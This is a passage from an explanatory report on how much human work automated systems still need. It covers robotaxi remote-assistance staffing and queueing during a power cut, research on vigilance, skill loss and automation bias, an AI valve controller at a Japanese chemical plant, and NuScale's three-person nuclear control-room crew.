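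Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, modelled a more demanding kind of help. When a car approaches something it is unsure about, a computer simulates many ways the scene could develop and sends each one to a different person, who chooses what the car should do. The car then has a response ready if any of those scenarios happens. Each request therefore creates a batch of jobs, and larger batches are safer because they cover less likely events.

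Daw and colleagues assumed that each job takes a minute on average and set the staffing so that all the operators would be busy at once only 0.1 per cent of the time. For the busiest hour in the New York area, with 9.3 million vehicles that each disengage about once in 11,000 miles, they found that the centre would need 27.1 operators for each job in a batch. Batches of 100 would take about 2,700 operators and batches of 500 about 13,600. They also modelled a fleet of 1,000 taxis that disengaged more often. Even with batches of 500, it needed at most 1,000 operators, no more than the number of safety drivers needed to put one in every taxi.

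In the model by Daw and colleagues, doubling the size of the batches exactly doubles the number of operators, but doubling the number of requests less than doubles it. For example, Los Angeles has more than twice the traffic of Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times as many operators. They warn that planners who treat batches as just a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people. If the same number of calls in the invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles arrived ten at a time, the average number of busy helpers would still be 17, but the rule of thumb would give about 36 helpers instead of 25.

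Trucks that can't drive themselves at all, and that people drive remotely for the whole journey, are at the other extreme. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulated Dutch freight traffic and found that a firm would never need more than 0.6 operators per truck to avoid delays, and that 0.4 could be enough if it accepted a small delay. The firm saves labour only because a driver can switch to another truck while the first loads or unloads. The simulation left out truck drivers' other work, which somebody at the depot might still have to do.

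### What robotaxi firms have disclosed

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives rare staffing figures from a working service. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. The agents answer specific questions from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car can use or reject their advice.

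These figures work out to about 43 vehicles per agent. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of duty time a week, or roughly 1.8 minutes per ride. That is far less time than a taxi driver spends, since the driver is occupied for the whole ride and the drive to the next passenger. But the figure covers only remote assistance, not the people who clean and charge the cars, the field staff who go out to stranded ones, or customer support.

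The number of vehicles per agent also differs from the fan-out, because some of the 3,000 vehicles are parked at any given time and some of the 70 agents are waiting for a call. Still, the ratio suggests that Goodall's assumption does not fit today's robotaxis. If Waymo's cars needed only five minutes of help every 397 hours, the entire fleet would keep less than one person busy.

Waymo's fleet has grown since then. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026, though Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). At February's ratio, a fleet that size would need 93 to 105 agents on duty. The true number could be lower, since a larger fleet needs proportionally less spare capacity and the software may have improved. It could also be higher, because cars in a new city encounter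 unfamiliar situations. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reported that the cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for as the service spread to 15 American cities.

Staffing figures aren't enough to determine how often the cars call for help. Suppose Waymo's 70 agents spend half their duty time answering calls, or about 0.9 minutes per ride. That would be nearly two calls per ride if each call takes 30 seconds, but only one call every five or six rides if each takes five minutes.

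In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. The office argues that the companies are hiding how autonomous the cars really are. The companies say their cars can do all the driving safely without remote help. The office doubts this, citing a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

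A company that published its rate of requests would need to define a request. One company might count every question a car sends, and another only the times a car cannot continue without an answer. Outsiders would also need to know how long each request takes. Even a rough figure for each company would show whether its cars were improving from year to year.

The number of cars one person can look after depends on the kind of help they need as well as how often they need it. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. While an operator is driving a car, it has no neglect time, and the operator can't look after any others. Moving a car half a mile at 10 mph takes three minutes, whereas confirming that a junction is clear might take a few seconds. A company whose staff sometimes drive the cars may therefore need more people than one whose staff only give advice,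 even if both companies' cars need help equally often.

### When every vehicle calls at once

The Erlang C formula assumes that calls are independent, but vehicles in the same city share the same weather, roads and power supply. Suppose a citywide event makes the 1,000 hypothetical vehicles need help after 9 minutes instead of 59. Their fan-out falls from 60 to 10, so the firm, which has 25 helpers, needs 100 just to keep up.

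Those 25 helpers can free only 25 vehicles a minute. Each freed vehicle runs for 9 minutes, so once the queue reaches a steady length, about 225 vehicles (25 × 9) are running. Another 25 are getting help, and the other 750 are waiting. At 25 a minute, a vehicle that joins the back of the queue waits 30 minutes.

If the calls come at random, more than half the fleet has stopped within ten minutes. After neglect time returns to 59 minutes, the helpers need nearly an hour to clear the backlog, because the vehicles they free keep making ordinary calls for help.

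Something similar happened to Waymo on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo gives its account in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, traffic jammed, and police had to direct vehicles through junctions. The city's Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay at home.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. They could do this without help, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But sometimes a car sent an agent a request to confirm that it was making the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was small, and they had caused no difficulty in smaller power cuts. This time, cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer in streets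 that were already congested, which made the congestion worse.

The timing of the requests probably mattered more than the total number, because a car at a junction needs an answer within seconds. Even if all 7,000 crossings had led to a one-minute request, the 70 agents that Waymo reported two months later could have answered them in 100 minutes, provided that they had no other calls. That would have been manageable if the requests were spread over a whole day.

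As the power cut went on and officials urged people to keep off the streets, Waymo paused its service in the area. It directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The invented fleet shows why parking vehicles can cause little loss of service. With 25 helpers and a fan-out of 10, the firm can support at most 250 vehicles. If it parks the other 750 somewhere safe, nearly as many vehicles keep running as before, but 750 fewer are standing in the road.

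Hiring enough remote operators for the worst day would be expensive, and sometimes impossible. Goodall considers what would happen if a government used road closures or jammed signals to stop every automated vehicle in Boston at once. About 147,000 vehicles would need a remote operator, nearly eight times the 19,072 operators estimated for the whole country.

The alternative is to prevent the calls. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, analysed automated cars joining a motorway. In their scheme, a remote supervisor takes control only if the joining car and another car could both reach the merging point within the next few seconds. If the automated cars already on the motorway share their plans and make room, the need for supervisors falls by orders of magnitude. The number of supervisors per automated car also falls as more of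 the traffic becomes automated, because more nearby cars can cooperate. This result comes from mathematical analysis of a simplified ring road and assumes that the cars can communicate reliably, which may not be possible during a power cut.

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo also chose to reduce the number of calls. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. This lengthened their neglect time for this kind of disturbance. The invented firm could do the same, but its 25 helpers can keep up with 1,000 vehicles only if neglect time stays above 39 minutes.

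The confirmation requests were a safety check, however, so Waymo's change really reduces the need for human effort only if its cars cross dark junctions just as safely without them. The best evidence would be how often agents had overruled a car's proposed action, but Waymo's account does not include that figure.

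## Why can the remaining human work become harder?

When machines no longer need the easiest kinds of help, their remaining calls for help are harder on average. Suppose remote helpers answer 80 easy calls of one minute each and 20 hard calls of five minutes each. If the machines stop making the easy calls, the total time falls from 180 minutes to 100, but the average length of a call rises from 1.8 minutes to five. The helpers also lose the easy calls that kept them familiar with the machines.

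The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, and took some examples from aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge describes designers who consider people unreliable and try to remove them from a system. These designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job.

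In an automated plant, the operator's remaining work is mainly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and enough knowledge to work out what has gone wrong, and both fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner and may be unable to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.

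An operator usually has to take over because something unusual has happened. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation has removed the everyday control work that would have prepared them.

Watching is also difficult because the operator can't check each decision as it happens. A firm installs a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is odd to rely on human judgement to spot the computer's mistakes if the firm chose the computer because that judgement wasn't good enough.

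Bainbridge also worried about future operators. Many automated plants in her time had operators who had once run them by hand, and she suspected that the plants relied on skills that later operators would never acquire.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, with few measurements. It explains how automation could make the remaining work harder, but not how much harder or how often. Later experiments have tested parts of the argument separately.

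### Losing attention

According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She based this on Norman Mackworth's experiments, which began in the 1940s with research on radar operators. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, summarises research in which most of the decline in performance came earlier, in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levelled off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. People miss more after this decline, but they don't stop noticing things altogether.

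*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested how well people watch the road for hazards in a simulated car that drives itself. Participants detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and tended to react more slowly as the drive went on. In a follow-up experiment, people's ability to respond to hazards that the car couldn't detect fell by as much as 21 per cent after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019).

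Manual drivers get tired too, so a decline in attention during automated driving doesn't prove that automation caused it. *Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study, compared automated with manual driving. Overall, reaction times to hazards did not differ significantly between the two or change significantly over time. However, they rose slightly during automated driving and stayed fairly stable during manual driving. This fits the idea that automation gradually reduces attention, but the effect was small.

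Even a modest loss of attention can be expensive for a firm that relies on people to watch its machines. The hypothetical parcel firm with one watcher per four robots paid for 250 minutes of watching per 100 deliveries. If it gives each watcher a half-hour rest after every half hour of watching to limit that loss, it pays for 500 minutes of staff time, half of which is rest.

The firm could use alarms instead, as Bainbridge recommends for rare events, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log so that they would look at the instruments, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

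### Losing track of the system

A person can be alert and still not know what a machine is doing. Researchers use the term *situation awareness* for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Someone who controls a process by hand builds up this knowledge as they work. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and neither does a driver whose car suddenly signals them to take the wheel.

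In a 1995 study, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The system helped to different degrees, from offering advice to making the decisions itself. When it failed, the participants had to decide alone, and those who had been less aware of the situation took longer.

A rank correlation measures how consistently a result rises or falls as the degree of automation increases. It is +1 if the result always rises, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the correlation was −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after the failure. It does not measure how much either one worsened.

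Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. In 1985, a China Airlines jet lost power in one engine, and the autopilot lowered the left wing to keep the aircraft on course, which concealed the trouble from the crew. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply, causing extensive damage. Bainbridge had warned of this two years earlier and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously.

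### Losing skill

Some recent evidence of skill loss comes from doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for finding growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

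The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the ability to recognise adenomas but searched less carefully once they were used to the AI pointing them out. Either change would be bad for patients whose doctor has to work without the AI. A doctor who has lost skill needs practice, but one who has stopped searching carefully may only need to know that the AI is off and change how they look.

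People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill, as Bainbridge feared. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. They randomly assigned the developers to work with or without an AI assistant, then gave them a quiz. Those who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and they were not significantly faster at the tasks. The study covered only a single session, so it doesn't show what developers learn over months of using AI at work.

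### Automation bias is a different problem

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite other evidence against it. It can affect alert, skilled and well-informed people. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave pilots in a flight simulator a false warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who responded shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. In interviews, the pilots had said that they wouldn't shut down an engine because of such a warning alone.

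Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. Omissions are harder to attribute to automation bias because inattention can also cause them. A doctor who overlooks a growth that the AI didn't mark may have trusted the AI too much or may have been tired.

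The distinction affects what an organisation should do. Shorter shifts may help a tired watcher but won't help someone who sees contrary evidence and dismisses it. More practice at flying by hand won't necessarily change how much a pilot trusts a warning.

### What 18 experiments found

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one stage of a task, such as analysing information, or if it also took over a later stage, such as choosing what to do. They calculated a rank correlation for each experiment and averaged the correlations.

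| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance while everything worked, but it tended to make people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. Wickens and his colleagues call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

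The evidence for lower workload was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In six of the 12 experiments, people reported less work as automation increased, in four there was no clear change, and in two they reported more. Research on cars is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found partly automated driving about as demanding as manual driving.

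Automation might not reduce workload. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

The sharpest change came when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In medicine, this is roughly the difference between suggesting a diagnosis and also recommending a treatment. Among experiments that included this change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. Onnasch and colleagues think that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so they recommend giving people some part in those choices wherever a person may have to take over.

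This recommendation is plausible, but the figure of −0.90, the sharpest result in the meta-analysis, is fragile because it rests on two experiments. Six experiments crossed the boundary, but only these two measured how people performed by hand after a failure, and both came from Onnasch and Manzey's research group.

These experiments are even less similar to the use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that generative AI automates all four stages at once, from acquiring information to specifying actions. Researchers established the lumberjack effect with trained operators doing tasks of limited scope, whereas most chatbot users have no such training and can ask about almost anything. The effect could be stronger or weaker for them, or take a different form.

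### Do professionals show the same trade-off?

Jamieson and Skraaning, who also object to levels of automation, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested it with eight licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures with four degrees of automation, one of which was fully manual. A computerised system guided them through the steps or carried some of them out. During the work, a valve failed to close.

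With more automation, the crews' measured awareness of the situation rose, and neither their workload nor their handling of the valve failure changed significantly. If the lumberjack effect had applied, both their awareness and their handling of the failure should have worsened.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, also reanalysed earlier simulator studies. In a 2009 study, automation took a nuclear plant from a cold start to 50 per cent of reactor power, and operators helped when something failed. Using performance data, video, interviews and a process expert's judgement, the researchers found that operators had probably lost track of the plant in 17 of 144 cases. After experts had examined those 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. In a 2002 study, automated procedures made routine work more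 efficient and had no measurable effect on awareness or on performance after failures. But most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and didn't have to use the automated system.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues dispute the 2020 conclusions in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection is that the valve failed while the system guiding the crews kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose the automation they rely on. A crew with a good automated procedure that is still working might well manage a broken valve better than a crew without one.

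They also question the measure of awareness, which was based on operators' judgments of how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. As automation increased, the crews also reported more of the difficulties that the lumberjack effect predicts when they rated their own experience. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance measures didn't show the same pattern.

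The experiment had only eight crews, so it could have missed a real effect. In reply, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more test scenarios. They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and it still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. Low statistical power alone is therefore not a convincing explanation, although the analysis could still have missed a smaller effect.

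The operators' training may explain part of the difference. Licensed crews know their plant well and work as a team, while most participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were students. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that experts responded differently, but only three of their 18 experiments used experts, too few to settle the question. The setting may also matter. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results can't simply be scaled up to a power station.

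Results from railway signalling also show that more automation doesn't always make disruptions harder to manage. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions. Performance also differed least from person to person at the highest degree of automation.

Differences in the kind of failure probably explain more of the disagreement than anything else. The simulator studies give good reason to doubt that automation always makes professionals worse at handling trouble in a plant. They provide much less evidence about what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice. To find out, researchers would need to make the guidance system fail unexpectedly with many more licensed crews.

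### Practice, adaptive automation and better displays

Bainbridge's simplest remedy for skill loss is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. Where that is too risky or expensive, they can practise on a simulator. A very basic simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge says training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

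Practice probably helps, since people are thought to lose skills because they stop practising. How much practice they need is less clear. The Polish study, for example, didn't test whether a weekly session without AI would have kept the doctors' detection rate up. Hospitals could find out fairly cheaply by randomly assigning some doctors to such sessions.

*Adaptive automation* changes what the machine does according to events or the person's condition. It might take over more when an operator is overloaded and hand work back when they have too little to do. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. People also developed healthier trust when the system adapted to events or to their state and made the changes transparent.

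A lower workload may not preserve skill. If the machine takes over whenever the work gets difficult, the person practises only the easy parts. To maintain skill, a system would sometimes have to give people difficult work in safe conditions, even though the machine could do it better.

Better displays are meant to help people keep track of the machine, for example by showing a process's intended values beside its actual ones so that an operator can see a deviation early. Several experiments have found that people recover better from automation failures when they can see what the automation is doing. But when Onnasch and colleagues compared their 18 experiments by type of display, they found no such benefit, possibly because there were too few experiments to reveal one.

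A display helps only if people look at it, and Bainbridge expected operators to ignore a screen if the computer behind it almost never failed. She also thought it dangerous to rely on computer displays that might be unavailable in an emergency. She therefore favoured a suggestion to wire the most important instruments directly to the plant and use computer screens for the details.

### Fewer minutes, more preparation

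Practice, simulator sessions and studying the machine take human time. They count as support work, which a firm can easily overlook when it calculates what automation has saved.

In a hypothetical plant, an operator steps in 100 times a year for 10 minutes each time, or 1,000 minutes in total. This is often enough that the operator needs no extra practice. Better automation then reduces the interventions to two a year, or 20 minutes. To stay ready for them, the operator now spends two hours a month on a simulator, or 1,440 minutes a year. Each minute of intervention therefore requires 72 minutes of practice. Total effort has risen to 1,460 minutes, but a firm that counts only the interventions will report a 98 per cent reduction in effort.

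Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, even though they rarely need a person to intervene. That investment can still be worthwhile, since a system that needs intervention only twice a year may also have fewer accidents and lose less production.

Sharing an operator between machines reduces the human time each machine needs. If one operator covers ten similar plants, they step in 20 times a year, for 200 minutes in total, and the same simulator sessions serve all ten. The time spent on practice and interventions falls to 164 minutes per plant. The operator also gets more real practice. In the invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each of the 25 remote helpers answers about 40 calls an hour, so they are unlikely to forget how to handle an ordinary one. They would still have to rehearse for a citywide power cut, which might happen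 only once in several years.

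## How much human control do factories and process plants still need?

Chemical works and power stations, the plants that Bainbridge mainly wrote about, still have operators on duty day and night after decades of automation. Machines make nearly all the small adjustments. Operators do the work that automatic control handles badly, and the law also requires them to be present at nuclear plants.

### The layers of control

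Engineers describe an industrial plant as a stack of layers. The international standard IEC 62264, based on the American standard ISA-95, numbers them from 0 to 4. The lower layers operate within seconds or less, while the top one covers planning weeks or months ahead.

| Level | What happens there | Work that usually stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The physical process, such as boiling a liquid or cutting metal | Cleaning, repairs, loading materials |
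| 1 | Sensors measure the process, and valves and motors act on it | Testing and replacing instruments |
| 2 | Automatic loops and operators keep the process on course | Setting targets, watching, answering alarms, taking over |
| 3 | The plant schedules production, quality checks and maintenance | Changing the schedule, investigating bad batches |
| 4 | The business plans orders, stocks and output | Deciding what to make and how much |

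Much of the automation at level 2 consists of PID loops (short for proportional, integral and derivative). A loop compares a measurement, such as the level of liquid in a tank, with its target, and uses the difference $e$ to set a valve:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the valve setting. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. A person chooses the target and the three constants, and the loop then works by itself.

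Many plants add advanced process control, which predicts how the process will respond and keeps updating the PID loops' targets. According to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, PID loops work poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and major changes in raw materials or machinery make advanced process control less effective. When rain suddenly cools the equipment, for example, experienced operators may have to suspend automatic control and change the settings themselves.

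Operators also have to respond to alarms. If each takes three minutes to understand and deal with, six alarms an hour take up 18 minutes, and 20 take up the whole hour. Even when the average rate is manageable, a burst of alarms can be dangerous. If a failed pump sets off 60 alarms in ten minutes, the operator has three hours of work to do in that time. Engineers can reduce this load without making the process more autonomous by removing alarms that need no response and combining those that have a single cause.

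### An AI that adjusts two valves

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI took over a level 2 task that conventional automation had failed to handle. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The 15-minute figure comes from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored account of a talk by a manager at ENEOS Materials, which now owns the plant.

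Yokogawa's AI learned to control the column by trial and error in a simulator, and engineers checked its behaviour against plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed the settings it proposed and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, it controlled the valves directly. It ran for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, without anyone taking over and without producing any substandard butadiene. At the old rate, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time.

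The operators stayed on duty. Yokogawa wrote in its summary of the test that "only monitoring was needed", but monitoring took some effort at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The operators later became comfortable with it, and they can still switch it off and return to conventional control. The AI works within fixed limits, and the plant's existing alarms remain active, as do the interlocks that block unsafe actions.

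Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant would formally adopt the AI after it had controlled the column for almost a year. According to the ENEOS manager, the AI used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control and coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years. Plant staff are still refining the model, which keeps the liquid within about 5 per cent of the target level. They would like to get within 2 per cent.

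These results all come from the vendor and its customer. They show that an AI can take over a frequent manual task for a long time, but Yokogawa's headline about controlling "a chemical plant" is too broad, because the AI adjusts two valves on one column. The companies also do not report the operators' working hours before and after, so nobody can calculate how much human effort the AI saved from their accounts alone.

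### Levels of autonomy in a plant

Yokogawa distinguishes three roles for AI in controlling a plant, which amount to a short scale of autonomy:

- The AI suggests targets, and operators decide whether to use them.
- The AI enters the targets for existing automatic loops.
- The AI sets valves directly where those loops don't work.

Like other scales of autonomy, this one doesn't show how much work is left for people. During the six-month trial at Yokkaichi, operators had to judge each of the AI's proposals and enter it by hand. If the AI made a proposal every 15 minutes around the clock, they reviewed about 17,500. Their work probably increased before it fell, because checking a proposal and typing it in can take longer than making a familiar adjustment.

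Yokogawa's definition of industrial autonomy and Pianca and Santucci's definition of autonomy both require learning, so they exclude a PID loop that holds a tank at the right level for a year without help. Yet that loop may need less human attention than an AI that engineers are still refining.

### Three operators for twelve reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets minimum control room crews for American nuclear plants, so plants can't cut their crews just because the machines need little attention. Under the NRC's older rules, each fuelled reactor needs a licensed operator at the controls. NuScale, which designs small reactors, wanted to run up to 12 of them from one control room. The rules would have required up to 12 operators at the controls, but in 2015 NuScale proposed a crew of six, according to the Federal Register's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification*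 (2023). The NRC accepted that number, and NuScale later asked for three.

Staffing one control room post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. At 40 hours per worker, that is 4.2 workers, before allowing for holidays and training. Cutting the crew on duty from six to three therefore removes the work of about 13 full-time employees.

NuScale supported its request with tests in a simulated control room for 12 reactors. *NuScale Power, LLC Submittal of the Approved Version of NuScale Topical Report* (Shaver, 2021) reproduces the NRC staff's evaluation, which describes three scenarios. In one, a reactor core was damaged whatever the crew did. In another, a serious event at one reactor coincided with trouble at a second. The third affected every reactor, and the crew had to shut them down by hand. NuScale also included automation failures in the scenarios.

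The crews completed every task except one administrative job with no deadline, which they set aside to deal with a more urgent problem. Average workload for the three posts ranged from 10 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100. The highest workload score was 80, for one supervisor's frustration during the core damage scenario. Situation awareness scores averaged 97 per cent.

NuScale also gave the three-person crews the scenarios it had originally used to test crews of six. The smaller crews completed all the timed tasks within the limits, with a workload similar to that of the larger crews and the same average awareness score of 93 per cent. This is better evidence for the smaller crew than the new scenarios alone, because both crew sizes faced the same problems.

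The tests have weaknesses. NuScale ran them itself, although NRC staff reviewed the method and watched recordings. Nearly everyone scored above 90 per cent for awareness, so the measure may be too easy to reveal a difference. All three operators were in the room throughout, whereas the staffing plan allows one to be elsewhere on the site. The NRC staff didn't consider this significant, because two operators could carry out the few actions that might be needed.

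That judgement depends more on the reactor than on the crew. Doane (2021) explains in *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* that automatic actions would put each reactor in a safe state for at least 72 hours without an operator, even assuming some failures. None of the accidents the plant is designed to withstand requires an operator to act. In the more extreme accidents that NuScale analysed, only two human actions were important, and one person could perform either from the control room. A small crew is easier to justify because a mistake or delay would matter less.

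NuScale's plan also removed the *shift technical advisor*, an engineer who advises the crew during abnormal events. The NRC had required this post after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. NuScale found that most of the advisor's 32 tasks duplicated the supervisor's work, and it gave the rest to other members of the crew. Displays continuously track the critical safety functions, which the advisor would otherwise have had to check on several separate indicators. If the crew meets a problem that its training doesn't cover, it has time to call engineers who aren't on shift.

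The NRC approved the three-person plan in 2021 with conditions, including that operators must still not need to act in any accident the plant is designed to withstand. NuScale had tested the plan for reactors producing 50 megawatts each. The NRC has since approved a design with larger reactors, Utility Dive reports, but its control room design was incomplete when the NRC reviewed it. A company that wants to run the larger reactors with a crew of three would have to show that the conditions still hold.

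### What US rules now allow

The law firm K&L Gates explains in *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) that the approaches the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had considered for small crews under its older rules would have required exemptions. The NRC finalised an alternative set of rules, called Part 53, in March 2026, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. An applicant can now propose its own crew and justify the number with an analysis of the work.

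The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) divides plants under Part 53 into two classes. In an "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plant, safety may depend on people responding to an accident. The owner must show that it will have enough operators to maintain the safety functions. A "self-reliant-mitigation" plant must be able to handle accidents without human action, and no credible human error may disable the features it relies on.

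Unlike most levels of autonomy, these classes depend on what happens in an accident, not on how much the machines do on an ordinary day. A plant could run itself for months and still belong to the first class if someone had to open a valve after a pipe broke.

Part 53 can reduce the number of operators, but even a self-reliant plant must have enough of them to monitor its fuelled reactors continually. They must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. They don't need the individually issued licences required for operators of the other class, but they still need training and examinations. The owner must also plan for support work such as maintenance, radiation protection, fire-fighting and security.

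These rules may change again. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul that would also apply to existing plants.

### Factories that run overnight

A machine shop can run its machines unattended overnight because a machine that stops safely usually only delays production. During the day, people load metal, replace worn tools and test the program on a first part. The next morning, they unload and measure the finished parts and find out why any machine has stopped.

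An unattended shift is a long period of neglect. If a machine stops at random once every $T$ hours of running on average, and nobody can restart it before the end of a shift of $S$ hours, its expected running time is

$$T\left(1 - e^{-S/T}\right)$$

Left unattended for a 16-hour evening and night, a machine that stops once every 50 hours on average will run for about 13.7 hours, while one that stops every 8 hours will run for only 6.9. In a shop with ten machines, a night worker who could restart each one within 15 minutes would add up to 22 machine-hours a night if the machines stopped every 50 hours, and up to 86 if they stopped every 8. The shop may do better with a night worker only in the second case.

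Product variety also limits the saving. Suppose it takes an hour to set up the machine for a new part, plus one minute of human work to load and check each piece. These invented figures give the human time per part:

| Parts in the batch | Human minutes per part |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 1 | 61 |

If a skilled worker could make the part by hand in ten minutes, automation would save human time only for batches of seven or more. A shop that makes one-off parts might therefore keep its skilled workers even if a machine could make every part perfectly.

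Easier programming can make automation worthwhile for smaller batches. Moniz describes robots that learn a path when a worker guides them through it, and software that turns a drawing made with a digital pen into a robot program. If such methods cut the setup from an hour to 15 minutes, a batch of ten would take 2.5 minutes of human work per part instead of seven, and automation would save time even for a batch of two.

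### Why plants stop short of full automation

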